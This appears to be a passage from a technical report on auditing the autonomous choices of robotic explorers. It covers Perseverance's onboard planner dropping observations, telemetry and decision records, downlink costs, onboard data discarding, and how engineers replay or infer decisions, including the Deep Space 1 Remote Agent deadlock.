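| Before the overrun | 13:00 | 13:00–13:40 | 13:40–14:00 |
| Planner, after the overrun | 13:20 | 13:20–14:00 | **Dropped** |
| Full search, after the overrun | 13:20 | 13:40–14:20 | 13:20–13:40 |

The drive runs 20 minutes over. The planner places the mosaic first because of its priority, and the mast is then busy until 14:00. The movie had to start by 13:50, so the planner drops it. A full search would have found that the mosaic could wait 20 minutes without breaking any limit, and the rover would have made both observations.

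The planner's method is to blame for losing the movie only if the drive overran by more than 10 minutes but no more than 30. The planner would have kept the movie after a shorter overrun, and after a longer one even a full search could not have fitted in both observations. A reviewer who finds the movie missing therefore needs to know when the drive ended before criticising the planner.

The team could have protected the movie by giving it the higher priority, because the mosaic would still have fitted after it. But the priorities would then have reflected how hard each observation was to schedule rather than how much the scientists wanted it. The team could also have set a cutoff to stop the drive before it used up the movie's time. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes a similar cutoff that stops earlier activities from pushing a drive past its last permitted start.

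Placing activities in strict priority order makes the schedule easier to follow. Within a round, an activity cannot lose its place to one of lower priority. A reviewer can go through the placements one at a time and find the point at which an observation ran out of valid start times. With a full search, the reviewer might have to compare whole schedules to find out why the planner chose one.

### Leaving out an observation

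Dropping the movie is a scientific decision because it changes what scientists can learn. Without the movie, they have no footage to show whether dust devils crossed the plain during that part of the afternoon. Yet nobody decided against it. The scientists asked for the movie, the operators sent a plan that included it, and the planner's only measure of its scientific value was its place in the order. The movie was lost because of a slow drive, a deadline and a priority that someone had assigned before the drive began.

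People have always left out observations too, but they usually knew it. Gaines quotes a Curiosity planning report from sol 1170, which records that the team dropped an activity for CheMin, the rover's mineral laboratory, and shortened some weather measurements to save power. When the onboard planner drops an observation, the closest thing to this kind of judgement is the priority order, which people set without knowing what would go wrong.

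JPL introduced the planner's powers gradually. In the first release, activities could start earlier or later and take more or less time, but their order stayed the same. The second release let the planner reorder activities and add optional ones. Waldram reports in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (2025) that the team assured scientists they would still control the content of their activities and when those activities were allowed to happen. That is accurate but incomplete, because the planner decides whether the rover takes the measurements in an optional activity.

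These omissions are unlikely to be random. The planner drops optional work when time or energy is short, which is more likely after a long overrun or when the rover needs extra heating. If it dropped weather observations mostly on cold sols, the remaining observations would make the weather look warmer than it was. Scientists could allow for this selection bias only if they knew which observations were missing and what the conditions were at the time. Atmospheric observations are especially vulnerable because the team often makes them optional, although Waldram says they overwhelmingly fit into the sol.

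The planner can also change an observation's value by changing when it runs. Waldram describes a dust-devil movie that ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for catching dust devils. The planner had no forecast of dust devils, so it could also have moved the movie to a worse time. The software includes a "preferred time" feature, but the team decided not to use it on Mars. The team also left several other features switched off because their value did not justify the effort of testing and supporting them. A reviewer therefore can't assume that every feature in the planner's code affected its decisions.

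An observation can go missing for many other reasons. Its permitted start times may have passed before the plan took effect, an earlier activity may have failed, or the team may not have sent the commands it needed. As with the gap in the imagined map of Triton, nobody can tell from the missing data alone which of these happened. To find out, engineers need the schedule summaries the rover returns, and they can also rerun the scheduling code on Earth from the recorded starting conditions.

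### Testing before use

JPL's test campaign began in October 2021, after Perseverance had landed, and most of the testing for the first release took place in spring 2022. Testing was difficult mainly because the number of possible outcomes grew with every new round of scheduling.

The engineers relied mainly on functional tests, which check one capability at a time, such as heating or dependencies. For the first release, Parjan and Gaines report 32 groups of tests covering 154 requirements. The team found 57 anomalies and resolved each one by changing the software or adding a rule for operators. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating. Reich and Chien later reported a total of 182 test cases in 35 groups.

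The team also converted plans that Perseverance had carried out under the old system and ran them with the planner in control. These included plans from fast driving between sols 385 and 410, which let engineers estimate how much farther the rover might have driven.

The tests ran on four systems of increasing fidelity:

| Test system | What was real | What was simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | The planner's software | Other flight software and all hardware |
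| Workstation Testset | All flight software | All hardware |
| Mission System Testbed | Flight software and flight computer | Battery, heating, mechanisms and instruments |
| Vehicle System Testbed | Software and hardware of a near-identical rover on Earth | None of the main systems |

Most of the formal testing took place on the Workstation Testset, which ran several times faster than real time.

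JPL had also planned a formal Monte Carlo campaign, in which engineers run a simulation many times with randomly varied inputs to see how often each outcome occurs. Reich and Chien explain that JPL dropped the campaign because real plans and flight data had superseded it. By the time of the tests, the team had about 500 sols of experience. Reich and Chien add that the campaign would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing.

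It is reasonable to call flown plans realistic, since they contain combinations of activities that the mission actually needs, but they are less useful for finding rare combinations of delays and temperatures that had not yet occurred. A Monte Carlo campaign could also have estimated how often the planner would drop low-priority observations, provided that the random inputs resembled conditions on Mars. The functional tests could not estimate this because they checked whether the planner followed its rules. In the chain of four activities, for example, dropping D was the correct result under one of the conditions.

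JPL then tested the planner on Mars in three steps between May and July 2023. The planner first controlled the rover for about 30 minutes with dummy activities, then handled communication windows, sleep and heating, and finally ran a full sol of real science and engineering work. In August, a rehearsal on the Earth-based rover met all its listed objectives except one, which it only partly met, on heating during the handover between two plans.

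### The operating record

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans covering over 700 sols. The rover had carried out more than 12,000 activities that scientists and engineers requested, driven over 20 km under the planner's control and collected more than 10 rock cores. One core, Sapphire Canyon, came from a rock with features that might be signs of ancient life. The planner controlled the schedule on the sol when the rover took that core, but this does not mean it chose the rock.

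Few faults have caused the rover to lose an activity. Gaines counted two such cases in the first year. In one, the planner failed to schedule an activity, partly because of a software flaw. In the other, an unusual way of starting a plan exposed a flaw that led the rover to reject the plan file. Waldram counted six anomaly reports related to activity failures up to early 2025 across the whole system, including tools on Earth. More than half of them were mainly about heating. None of the anomalies forced the team back to the old system. The planner can also drop an observation while working as intended, as in the invented example, and these counts don't include such cases.

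Chien's 2025 talk gives a more direct measure of omissions. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting at sol 1319, 96% of optional activities ran successfully. The other 4% were either left out by the planner or failed after starting. The analysis did not measure how often the rover missed mandatory activities.

The evidence for higher productivity is promising but harder to interpret. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026) reported that the planner had raised Perseverance's science productivity by more than 10%, and attributed the finding to a paper. The published summary of the result does not specify how the paper measured productivity, so the figure could mean more activities per sol, more time spent on measurements or fewer sols to complete the same campaign.

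Chien's analysis gives a smaller figure with a clearer basis. Optional activities added about 7.7% to the rover's directly planned activities. This figure counts activities, so a short weather movie may count as much as a long chemical scan, and no parallel rover ran the old system for comparison. It also leaves out a benefit Chien considers more valuable, that the rover saves enough energy to avoid some recharging sols and so finishes its main science sooner. The 7.7% and the "more than 10%" may therefore measure different things.

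In its first year, the planner also added nearly 800 metres of driving, including up to 75 metres on a single drive. It improved data from SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm that looks for minerals and organic compounds, because more accurate heating let the instrument work closer to its ideal temperature. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), who all belong to the team behind the planner, likewise report in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly.

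## What the explorer records, sends home and discards

Anyone reviewing a choice made by AEGIS, PIXL or the onboard planner has only the evidence that the rover recorded and sent to Earth. That evidence includes telemetry, which is data about the spacecraft's own condition and actions. In *Flight Software Case Study*, Carsten (2024) calls telemetry the only visibility engineers have into what the vehicle is doing.

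### Three kinds of telemetry

Castano and colleagues describe three general types of data that JPL's engineers use to analyse a mission:

- Time series are repeated measurements of one quantity, such as a battery's charge or a motor's temperature.
- Event records (EVRs) are short time-stamped messages that flight software writes when something happens. The text of the message can include details of the vehicle's state.
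- Data products are files that can hold almost anything, including pictures, detailed motor histories and snapshots of memory. The program that writes a data product also gives it a priority, which determines its place in the queue for downlink.

A reviewer may need all three. In the invented example of the lost dust-devil movie, an event record could show when the drive ended, a time series could show how much charge the battery had left, and a data product could contain the schedule that left out the movie.

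A time series can also be too coarse to show the cause of a problem. On sol 1536, the mechanism that pushes Curiosity's drill bit towards the rock stalled. Engineers repeated the movement while recording the motor 512 times a second, or once every 6.6 degrees of rotation. They saw that the motor slowed sharply once per turn. The rover often records motors only eight times a second. At that rate they would have had less than one sample per turn, and the pattern would have been much harder to find.

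The first record of a scientific choice may be the only one, because scientists cannot repeat an afternoon on Mars to find out what a camera would have seen. The engineers, by contrast, could move the drill again because the fault was still there.

### What a complete decision record would hold

A complete decision record would include the instructions and settings in force, the software version, the inputs, the alternatives with their scores or the reasons for rejecting them, and the output. An auditor also needs evidence of what the rover did next and the name of whoever approved the plan.

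The main record from Perseverance's planner is a data product called PlanSummary, which Reich and Chien describe as a snapshot of the entire schedule. It gives the state of each activity and the initial and final conditions. *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the returned data cover the activities that have run and the planner's prediction for the rest of the schedule. Software on Earth uses these data to make an "as-run" copy of the plan, because the real timing can differ greatly from the schedule the team saw before uplink.

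| Item in a complete record | What the team has for Perseverance's planner | What a reviewer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and settings | The plan file, with each activity's priority, expected duration, power use, permitted times and dependencies | Any planner settings stored separately on the rover |
| Software version | The release that engineers installed | A reliable link between the release and the sol under review |
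| Inputs | The initial conditions in PlanSummary | The measurements behind those conditions, if their accuracy is in doubt |
| Alternatives | The state of each activity in the schedule | The start times the planner ruled out, and the limit that excluded each one |
| Output | The schedule in PlanSummary | Snapshots from the other rounds of planning that sol |
| Execution | The as-run data and event records | The science data, to confirm that the measurement worked |
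| Approval | Planning records on Earth | The names and roles of the people who approved the plan |

The biggest gap in the record is the alternatives the planner rejected. A snapshot could show that the planner had left out the dust-devil movie, but not that it had ruled out every start time because the mast was busy until 14:00. Engineers have to rerun the scheduling code to recover the rejected options and the reasons.

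Each snapshot also covers only one round of planning, and an average sol has about 16. Someone with only the last snapshot of the sol might see that the movie was missing without knowing when it dropped out or what had changed just before.

PIXL's record lacks the rule that triggered each longer measurement. The input image is the most important item in AEGIS's record because only it can show a rock that Rockster missed. It is also the largest item.

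### Why the rover does not send everything

Carsten notes that every engineering file the rover routinely sends leaves less room on the link for science data, which is probably the main reason the mission exists. According to Gaines, the planner also treats data volume as a limited resource. A large record of its choices could therefore, in principle, take the place of an optional observation.

The rovers also share the relay orbiters with other science. Gladden and Waggoner explain in *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars, 1972 to 2024* (2025) that an orbiter can return less of its own data when it carries a rover's. When they wrote, no NASA or European orbiter at Mars had been dedicated entirely to relay. Two proposals for such an orbiter, to launch in 2009 and 2022, ended for lack of money.

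Space is tightest on the decisional pass, which carries the data needed to make the next plan. A full account of the previous day's choice is a low priority for that pass unless something went wrong.

A rough calculation shows how much the contents of the record matter. *Communications With Earth*, an older page about Curiosity's radio links, gives 100 to 250 megabits for a relay pass of about eight minutes, and 500 to 32,000 bits per second for the direct link to Earth. Suppose that target-selection software uses an uncompressed stereo pair of pictures, each 1,024 pixels square with 8 bits per pixel, and that a summary of its choice lists 20 candidates with 15 numbers each, at 32 bits per number. The pictures would take about 16.8 megabits and the summary 9,600 bits. Perseverance also adds about 111 bytes of standard information, such as the rover's position, to every data product.

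| | Stereo pair | Summary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Size | 16.8 megabits | 0.0105 megabits |
| Share of a 250-megabit pass | 6.7% | 0.004% |
| Share of a 100-megabit pass | 17% | 0.01% |
| Time at 32,000 bits per second | 8.7 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| Time at 500 bits per second | 9.3 hours | 21 seconds |

The pictures take up 1,600 times as much of the link as the summary. A mission can still send one pair, especially if the planners want to see the same scene anyway, but software that analyses pictures continuously uses many more. The computer that helps Perseverance drive keeps roughly the last 540 pictures it used. At the size assumed here, they would total 4.5 gigabits, more than the 3.2 gigabits a day that the orbiters averaged for both rovers in early 2026. Even compressed to an eighth of their size, they would fill 18% of that capacity.

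The link has improved. *Martian armada* (Talcott, Kelly and Jaeger, 2016) gives a figure of about 700 megabits a sol for traffic from Curiosity and Opportunity through the two main relay orbiters. The 2026 average is more than four times as high, but the extra capacity could just as easily go to larger pictures and longer scans as to decision records.

Planner records are much smaller than pictures. If a snapshot used 40 bytes for each of 100 activities, 16 snapshots would take about half a megabit per sol. A trace of every start time the planner considered in every round would be larger, and Reich and Chien say that the team had to balance visibility into the planner against data volume. Splitting the trace into many tiny files would not help, because each file would carry 111 bytes of standard information. Carsten also reports that large numbers of small files made Perseverance's transmission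 software fall behind, which wasted part of the relay pass.

### Records that survive only when something looks wrong

Engineers can save transmission capacity by having the rover send a short summary first. They request the detailed file if the summary looks unusual, and may delete the file otherwise. This works well for a motor, because its minimum, maximum and average current will reveal many faults, but less well for a choice of rock. A summary with a high score for the chosen rock would look just as normal if the software had missed a better one, and the team might then delete the picture that showed the mistake.

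The rovers also use ring buffers, areas of memory in which new data continually replace the oldest. Perseverance's motor controller keeps about the last ten seconds of detailed history for each motor. If a motor fails, the software copies that history into a high-priority data product, so engineers receive it quickly. A poor scientific choice does not trigger this kind of copying, because every component may have worked correctly.

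The driving pictures have a ring buffer too. Engineers request a picture by counting back from the newest one, and the numbering changes when the rover takes more, so in practice they have to retrieve it before the next drive. Copying the pictures to the main computer is also slow. At about four stereo pairs a minute, the full buffer would take more than an hour. Carsten points out that the original specification did not require the buffer. An investigator who knows which pictures to request that day can use it, but it would probably not help a scientist who becomes suspicious a month later.

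### When the choice destroys the evidence

Onboard discarding is the hardest case for an auditor because the software's decision determines whether anyone can check it. In one of the Neptune scenarios that Castano and colleagues devised, software watches for magnetic reconnection, in which the field lines around a planet break and rejoin in a new arrangement. The software saves the detailed measurements for downlink if it detects an event and discards them otherwise.

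The following example uses invented numbers. In each case the software discards 1,000 stretches of data and sends 17 to Earth.

| | Events that occurred | Events detected | Events missed | False alarms | Stretches returned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Quiet period | 12 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Active period | 60 | 12 | 48 | 5 | 17 |

Scientists could find the five false alarms by examining the 17 stretches, but they could not tell whether the software had caught every event or only one in five, because any missed events would be in the deleted data. They might conclude that reconnection was rare at Neptune when the detector was poor at finding it.

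In another scenario, the software makes a less destructive choice. It keeps detailed measurements when the magnetic field is active and coarser averages when the field is quiet. If the software wrongly classifies an active period as quiet, scientists lose the detail but still have some evidence with which to question the classification.

Earth-orbiting satellites have used this kind of selection for years. On NASA's Earth Observing-1, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment software examined images for volcanic heat, floods, and changes in ice and cloud. It could schedule another observation of an interesting place and hold back images of little value to save downlink capacity. Reich and Chien list its planner, CASPER, as operational for more than 12 years between 2003 and 2017. If the software missed an eruption, people on the ground or another satellite might still have recorded it, but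 there would be no such independent record of what a spacecraft at Neptune missed.

More recent satellites use a method called dynamic targeting, in which software analyses a view of the ground ahead to aim the next observation. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*, set out the plan for CogniSAT-6, a small satellite launched in March 2024. The satellite tilts its camera 40 to 50 degrees forward to photograph ground it will pass over 60 to 90 seconds later. Its software looks for clouds or unusual heat and selects a target. The satellite then turns the camera almost straight down for the main picture. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) reports that by July 2025 CogniSAT-6 had demonstrated the method in orbit for avoiding clouds.

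The engineers considered reading out only some of the pixels or colour bands of the first picture, because a full readout could take too long. To check the software's choice, a reviewer would need that reduced picture, since a sharper one might show a cloud that the software could not have detected. The satellite can also start turning before the analysis is complete, so the turn itself is not evidence that the software found anything.

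Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite, which measures greenhouse gases, already avoids clouds in routine operation. It uses a camera to find clearer areas ahead and points its main instrument at them. The instrument never measures the places it avoids, so evidence is lost even though nothing is deleted. The camera's pictures may be the only record of what the satellite passed over.

Even those pictures may not explain the choice. *Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (2025) notes that many dynamic targeting methods are "greedy", meaning they take the observation with the highest immediate value within limits such as energy. The most valuable observations are of certain clouds if the mission studies storms, but of clear areas if it measures the ground. If the satellite skipped a clear area, the software might have mistaken it for cloud, or the satellite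 might have been short of energy. A reviewer would need the energy readings and the scientists' priorities to tell which.

### Keeping some of what the software rejects

The simplest protection is for the explorer to keep rejected data until people have seen a summary and had time to ask for more. This uses memory but takes up the link only when someone makes a request. It suits a rover that will still be in contact next week better than a spacecraft on a flyby, which may need the memory for its next observation. It also depends on someone having a reason to request the data.

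A random sample of the rejected data can provide that reason. In the Neptune example, keeping one in 50 of the 1,000 rejected stretches would add 20 to the 17 already going to Earth, more than doubling the volume. During the active period, those 20 would contain on average about one of the 48 missed events, which is little evidence but more than there would be without the sample. The sample has to be random because choosing the rejected stretches that the detector scored highest would tend to miss the kinds of event it handles badly.

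Thumbnails are best at exposing large mistakes. A version 128 pixels square contains one sixty-fourth as much data as the picture assumed earlier, so a mission could keep one for many more scenes. It would show whether the camera had pointed at the sky or whether cloud had filled the frame. However, a plume 20 pixels wide in the full picture would shrink to two or three pixels and could disappear into the noise.

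The option that sends the least data is to return only the detector's score for everything it rejected. A thousand scores at 16 bits each would take 2,000 bytes. From these, scientists could see whether many stretches of data had scored just below the threshold, which would suggest that the threshold was too strict. But if the detector could not recognise a certain kind of event, it would give that event a low score, and scientists would see no sign in the list that it had been missed.

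For a rover, delayed deletion and a small random sample would work well together. If the sample contained a missed event, the team could request other data recorded around the same time, because the rover would not yet have erased them. A flyby mission might not have time for a second request, so scientists would need to decide before the encounter how large a random sample to keep. The scores take up so little data that either mission could return all of them.

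### Black boxes and transparency standards

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed and relevant parts of its internal state, so that after an accident investigators could find out what had happened.

Part of this idea suits an explorer well. Perseverance's ring buffers already store motor data and driving pictures in a similar way, and a recorder for scientific choices could hold each input picture with the candidates and their scores. But investigators can't recover a recorder from Mars, as they often can from a robot on Earth, so its contents must come back over the same crowded link. Investigators also know to look after an accident, but nothing alerts them when the explorer misses a rock, so the recorder might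 overwrite the evidence before anyone asks for it.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out measurable levels of transparency for different groups, including users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. Designers can use the levels to specify how transparent a new system must be or to assess an existing one.

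IEEE 7001 would help a mission team decide what evidence to require before launch. The team could set a high level of transparency for investigators and a lower one for bystanders, since Mars has none. It would still have to decide how to divide the data link between evidence and science data, what share of rejected data to keep and how long to keep it. Those answers depend on the mission's memory, its data rate and how soon people can respond, so a general standard can't provide them. IEEE 7001 is therefore more useful to an explorer as a checklist, and the black box is more useful as a design for onboard storage.

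### Whether public archives mark machine choices

NASA's Planetary Data System makes mission data available to scientists who had no part in the mission's decisions. They may want to know whether a person or a machine chose a target, because software set to favor pale bedrock will produce a different set of measurements from a geologist who wants variety.

Researchers can use Perseverance's target names, such as AEGIS_0442B, and the Analyst's Notebook to see how a target fitted into the day's work. The PDS Geosciences Node, the part of the archive that holds much of the rover's data, provides the Notebook, which lets users explore the data by sol, location and instrument in the context of the mission's operations.

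A label in the target's name is lost, though, if someone copies the chemical results into a new table without the names. The name also leaves out the target profile and the rejected candidates. Pointing refinement is harder to label because a person chooses the target and AEGIS then moves the aim to a particular vein. If the target kept the name people gave it, the name would not show the software's part in the choice. The planner's omissions are the hardest to label because a movie that the rover never made produces no science file.

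The archive's Sample Dossier is a model for a fuller record. It combines scientific measurements and relevant engineering data for the rock samples that Perseverance drilled. A similar collection for the rover's autonomous choices could link each target to its profile, input image and list of candidates. It could also list the optional observations that the planner dropped, with the temperature and battery charge at the time. Scientists studying the weather in Jezero Crater could then check whether the missing observations came mostly from cold sols.

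## Reconstructing a decision by rerunning it or inferring it

Engineers can reconstruct a robotic explorer's decision in two ways. If they have its software and the inputs it had at the time, they can rerun the decision on Earth. If some of those inputs never reached Earth, they have to infer the decision from the data that did arrive, using models of the vehicle, its surroundings and its software. Rerunning is usually more reliable but needs a more complete record.

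### What test_gen recovers

Reich and Chien describe test_gen, JPL's diagnostic tool for replaying the decisions of Perseverance's onboard planner. It reruns the planner's scheduling code from the initial conditions in flight. The rover returns those conditions in PlanSummary, its snapshot of the schedule, but not the steps that led to the schedule. The schedule goes through many versions within a single round of planning, and by January 29, 2025 the planner had completed 6,917 rounds on Mars. On Earth, engineers can rerun just the rounds that interest them and save every step.

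The result is a full trace of the scheduling steps. The tool also rebuilds the planner's forecasts of energy and peak power, and shows which resources were reserved for which activities. In the invented example of the lost dust-devil movie, the trace would show the step where the movie had no valid start times left.

Engineers first need to check that the replay produces the schedule the rover reported. If it doesn't, something in the replay differs from what happened on Mars. A match is good evidence that the replay is accurate, but not proof, because different causes can produce the same schedule. For example, the planner would also have dropped the movie if the battery had been too low, and the remaining activities could have been identical. Engineers can make such a coincidence less likely by also comparing the final conditions of each round, which PlanSummary includes.

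Once a replay matches, engineers can use it to test explanations that they could otherwise only argue for. For example, they could give the movie a higher priority than the mosaic, rerun the code, and see whether both observations now fit.

The replay needs the same code, settings and inputs as the original run. The software must also be deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same result when these are unchanged.

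### The same code and settings

Replaying an old choice with the current software can give the wrong answer. The planner might produce a schedule the rover never had, or a later fix might hide the flaw behind the original choice. JPL's engineers dealt with a similar problem when they moved from release S7 of the flight software to the next, S8, which contained fixes to the planner. Parjan and Gaines report that the team reran a large share of its test procedures on S8 and noted any differences from the earlier runs. To replay choices from years ago, a mission has to keep every release it has used, along with computers or simulators that can still run them.

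Settings can matter as much as code. One parameter limits how many activities the planner considers at a time. In one test, engineers gave the planner 20 activities and set the limit to 10. The first schedule contained the ten activities with the highest priority, the second round added five more, and the third added the last five. The team also tested a limit of 5. If the rover had used a limit of 10 and a reviewer replayed the first round with a limit of 5, the replay would leave out five of the ten scheduled activities, and the reviewer might conclude that the planner had rejected them.

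Some settings are in separate tables, including how long each part needs to warm up. Reich and Chien explain that testers changed the warm-up tables to make the planner schedule heating in particular ways. A replay of a cold morning therefore needs the tables that were on the rover that day.

### The same inputs

An experiment on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999 showed that engineers can easily be wrong about the inputs. For parts of one week, a program called Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft. It made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults, including some the team simulated as a test.

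*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) recounts that when the planner began searching for its first plan on May 17, it took a different route than it had in tests on Earth. This puzzled the team because conditions on the spacecraft seemed nearly identical to those on the ground. The cause was a file listing goals for photographing asteroids. The spacecraft's copy differed from the one on the test computer, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, though it still produced a correct plan.

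The engineers noticed the difference because the planner sent back information about its search. If it had sent only the finished plan, they might have kept assuming that their test computer had the same inputs as the spacecraft. Files that people supply are easy to overlook in a replay because the team believes it already has them. To reveal a mismatch, a spacecraft could return a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, with each decision. A 32-bit checksum takes four bytes, and if it didn't match the checksum of the file on Earth, engineers would know they had the wrong copy.

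A replay also has to use the information the software had, even if that information was wrong. In a second run on May 21, other software on Deep Space 1 failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state. Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence, but its internal record no longer matched the spacecraft's real condition. If engineers had replayed the decision using the engine's true state, Remote Agent would probably have continued the start-up, and stopping would have looked like a mistake.

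### When timing decides the outcome

The most serious problem in the experiment came on the second day. At about 7 a.m. on May 18, the team realised that Remote Agent had not ended a period of ion-engine thrust as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the part of the program that carried out plans had stopped.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains the fault. Two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, were exchanging signals. Before going to sleep, the first thread checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived while it was busy. The program then failed in four steps:

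1. The first thread checked the counter and found no new signal.
2. Before it went to sleep, the second thread sent a signal.
3. The first thread went to sleep anyway, because it had already made its check.
4. The second thread could not send another signal until it heard from the first, so it waited too.

Programmers call this a deadlock. They can prevent it with a critical section, which stops anything from interrupting the program between the check and the sleep. The critical section was missing here, but the program would deadlock only if the signal arrived in that very short gap. The threads had gone through the same exchange thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock, and more than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the fault.

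The engineers used low-level commands, which the program could still accept, to gather information before they stopped the experiment. By late afternoon they had found the missing critical section. If they had only replayed the plan with the same code, settings and inputs, the plan would almost certainly have worked, and they might have wrongly looked for the cause in the spacecraft's hardware.

The deadlock left the program stuck in its faulty state, which helped the investigators. A timing fault that made a rover choose one rock over another would leave much less evidence, because the program would keep running and might soon overwrite it.

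Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center found the same fault by another method. The Remote Agent team gave the group the source code without saying where the error was, though the group knew it involved communication between the planner and the part that carried out plans. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others built a simplified version and ran a model checker, a program that examines every possible order of events. The model checker had found the deadlock within a weekend. The group had an advantage because it had found an error of the same form in another part of Remote Agent in 1997.

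A model checker can show that a fault could have happened, but engineers need evidence from the spacecraft to show that it did happen on a particular day. Finding no errors would not have shown that the software had none, because the group had simplified the code by hand without proving that the simplified version kept all of the original's errors.

Another option is to record the order in which threads run, so that a replay can force the same order. This would reproduce a timing fault exactly. But threads can switch many times a second, so the record would be large.

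The mission team decided not to send the corrected code to Deep Space 1 because the engineers had not tested it enough and thought the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. The second run therefore used software with a known fault. Someone reviewing that run later could easily assume the team had installed the correction, and replay the wrong version.

A single round of planning on Perseverance is less exposed to this kind of problem, because the planner starts from a set of conditions and places activities in order of priority. Timing can still affect the schedule through the commit window, a short period in which the planner cannot schedule new activities to start because it is still running. JPL studied a version that would adjust the window to the planner's expected running time, but decided the gain did not justify the extra complexity. The fixed window also makes replay easier,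 because with an adjustable one the schedule could have depended on how busy the rover's computer was.

Replaying a whole sol is harder than replaying one round because the plan controller adjusts start times between rounds. Engineers need the event records from the time between rounds to connect one round to the next.

### Learned models on parallel hardware

Replay is less exact when a learned model, such as a neural network, makes the choice. Some models are designed to use chance. A language model, for example, often picks each word at random from several likely ones, so a replay needs the seed, the starting number that determined those picks.

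A model that doesn't use chance can still give slightly different results when rerun, because computers round numbers and the order of additions can change the rounding. A computer that keeps only four digits would round 1,000 plus 0.4 back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 would give 1,001 after rounding. Real computers keep many more digits, but a neural network also does many more additions. Parallel processors such as graphics chips split long sums into pieces and may combine the pieces in a different order each time. A different chip may also split the sums differently, so a replay on Earth could differ from the original every time.

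These differences matter mostly when a choice is close. If a network gives one rock a score of 0.71 and another 0.52, rounding is very unlikely to change which rock it picks. But if the scores are 0.6130001 and 0.6130000, the replay could pick the other rock even when it is working correctly. Language models are more sensitive because each word depends on the words before it, so a tiny difference that changes one word early in a plan can change everything after it.

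For learned models, engineers should compare the rerun's scores with the original scores, as well as the final choice, and decide in advance how large a difference they will accept. They can also replay the choice many times. If 98 of 100 replays select the same rock, rounding and chance probably had little effect. If the replays split 55 to 45 between two rocks, the choice was close to chance, and a detailed geological explanation of it would be misleading.

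A mission can make these replays more exact. Some software can keep the order of additions fixed, though this usually makes it slower, and engineers can keep a copy of the flight hardware on Earth. The explorer can also send back the scores with its choice, which takes only a few bytes per candidate.

### Inferring what the explorer did not send

Replay is impossible if an essential input is missing. In the imagined Neptune mission, the software might search hundreds of pictures for plumes, but the spacecraft could send only a few of them to Earth. In their 2021 study, Castano and colleagues described how models could fill such gaps.

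The models describe what affects what. A magnetometer reading, for example, depends on the magnetic field and on whether the instrument is working. The model of the software links its goals to its actions, such as taking measurements more often when the field is changing quickly. The engineers join these models in a factor graph, a network that connects the unknown quantities to the evidence about them. Each connection, or factor, expresses how well certain values fit together. Multiplying the factors shows how probable a complete account of events is, compared with other accounts:

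probability of an account ∝ f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Suppose four consecutive magnetometer readings are 50, 51, 90 and 52. The field may have jumped and then fallen back, or the third reading may be faulty. The software solves the graph with and without that reading, and compares how well each solution fits the other readings and the expected behaviour of the field.

Leaving out a reading always makes the remaining data easier to fit, so the comparison is fair only if it also accounts for how unlikely a fault is. A model that overestimates the probability of faults will attribute real discoveries to broken instruments, and one that underestimates it will report faulty readings as discoveries.

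This approach works best for planners designed explicitly to achieve goals. Planners that follow rules of thumb are harder to model this way, and Perseverance's planner is closer to that kind because it places activities one at a time without revisiting earlier placements. For such planners, Castano and colleagues suggest putting the actual flight code into the model, which reproduces the software's behaviour more accurately but makes the reasons for it much harder to see.

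Using the flight code in this way combines replay with inference. In the example of the lost movie, suppose the message recording the end of the drive never arrived, and engineers know only that the drive ended between 13:05 and 13:25. They could run the planner once for each minute in that range and discard the runs that don't match what happened. The planner would have kept the movie if the drive had ended by 13:10, so the drive must have ended later. In all the remaining runs, a full search would have saved the movie. The engineers could therefore conclude that the planner's method caused the loss without knowing exactly when the drive ended.

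They would be less sure if the drive might have ended as late as 13:45, because after 13:30 even a full search could not have found time for both observations. But the time on the first picture of the mosaic would probably settle the question, since in this example the planner starts the mosaic as soon as the drive ends.

### Ten looks for a plume

Inference is harder when the missing information concerns a world we know little about. Castano and colleagues ask how an operator should interpret a report that the software found no plume on Triton. There may have been no plume, the detector's threshold may have been too high, or the camera's sensitivity may have been set wrongly.

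Readers can work out a simplified version of the problem by hand, using invented numbers. The software looks for a plume ten times and finds none. Engineers believe a plume is present in 30% of looks. A correctly set detector misses 20% of plumes, while an incorrectly set one misses 95%. Before the flyby, the engineers thought there was a 5% chance that the detector was set incorrectly. The example ignores false alarms and treats the looks as independent.

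A sound detector would find a plume in 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of looks, so it would find nothing in the other 76%. A misset detector would find a plume in only 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of looks, and nothing in 98.5%. After ten looks without a detection, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the detector is misset:

(0.05 × 0.985¹⁰) / (0.05 × 0.985¹⁰ + 0.95 × 0.76¹⁰) ≈ 0.41

The chance of a misset detector has risen from 5% to about 41%. But the result is very different if plumes are present in only 5% of looks:

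| | Plumes in 30% of looks | Plumes in 5% of looks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that a sound detector finds nothing in ten looks | 6.4% | 66% |
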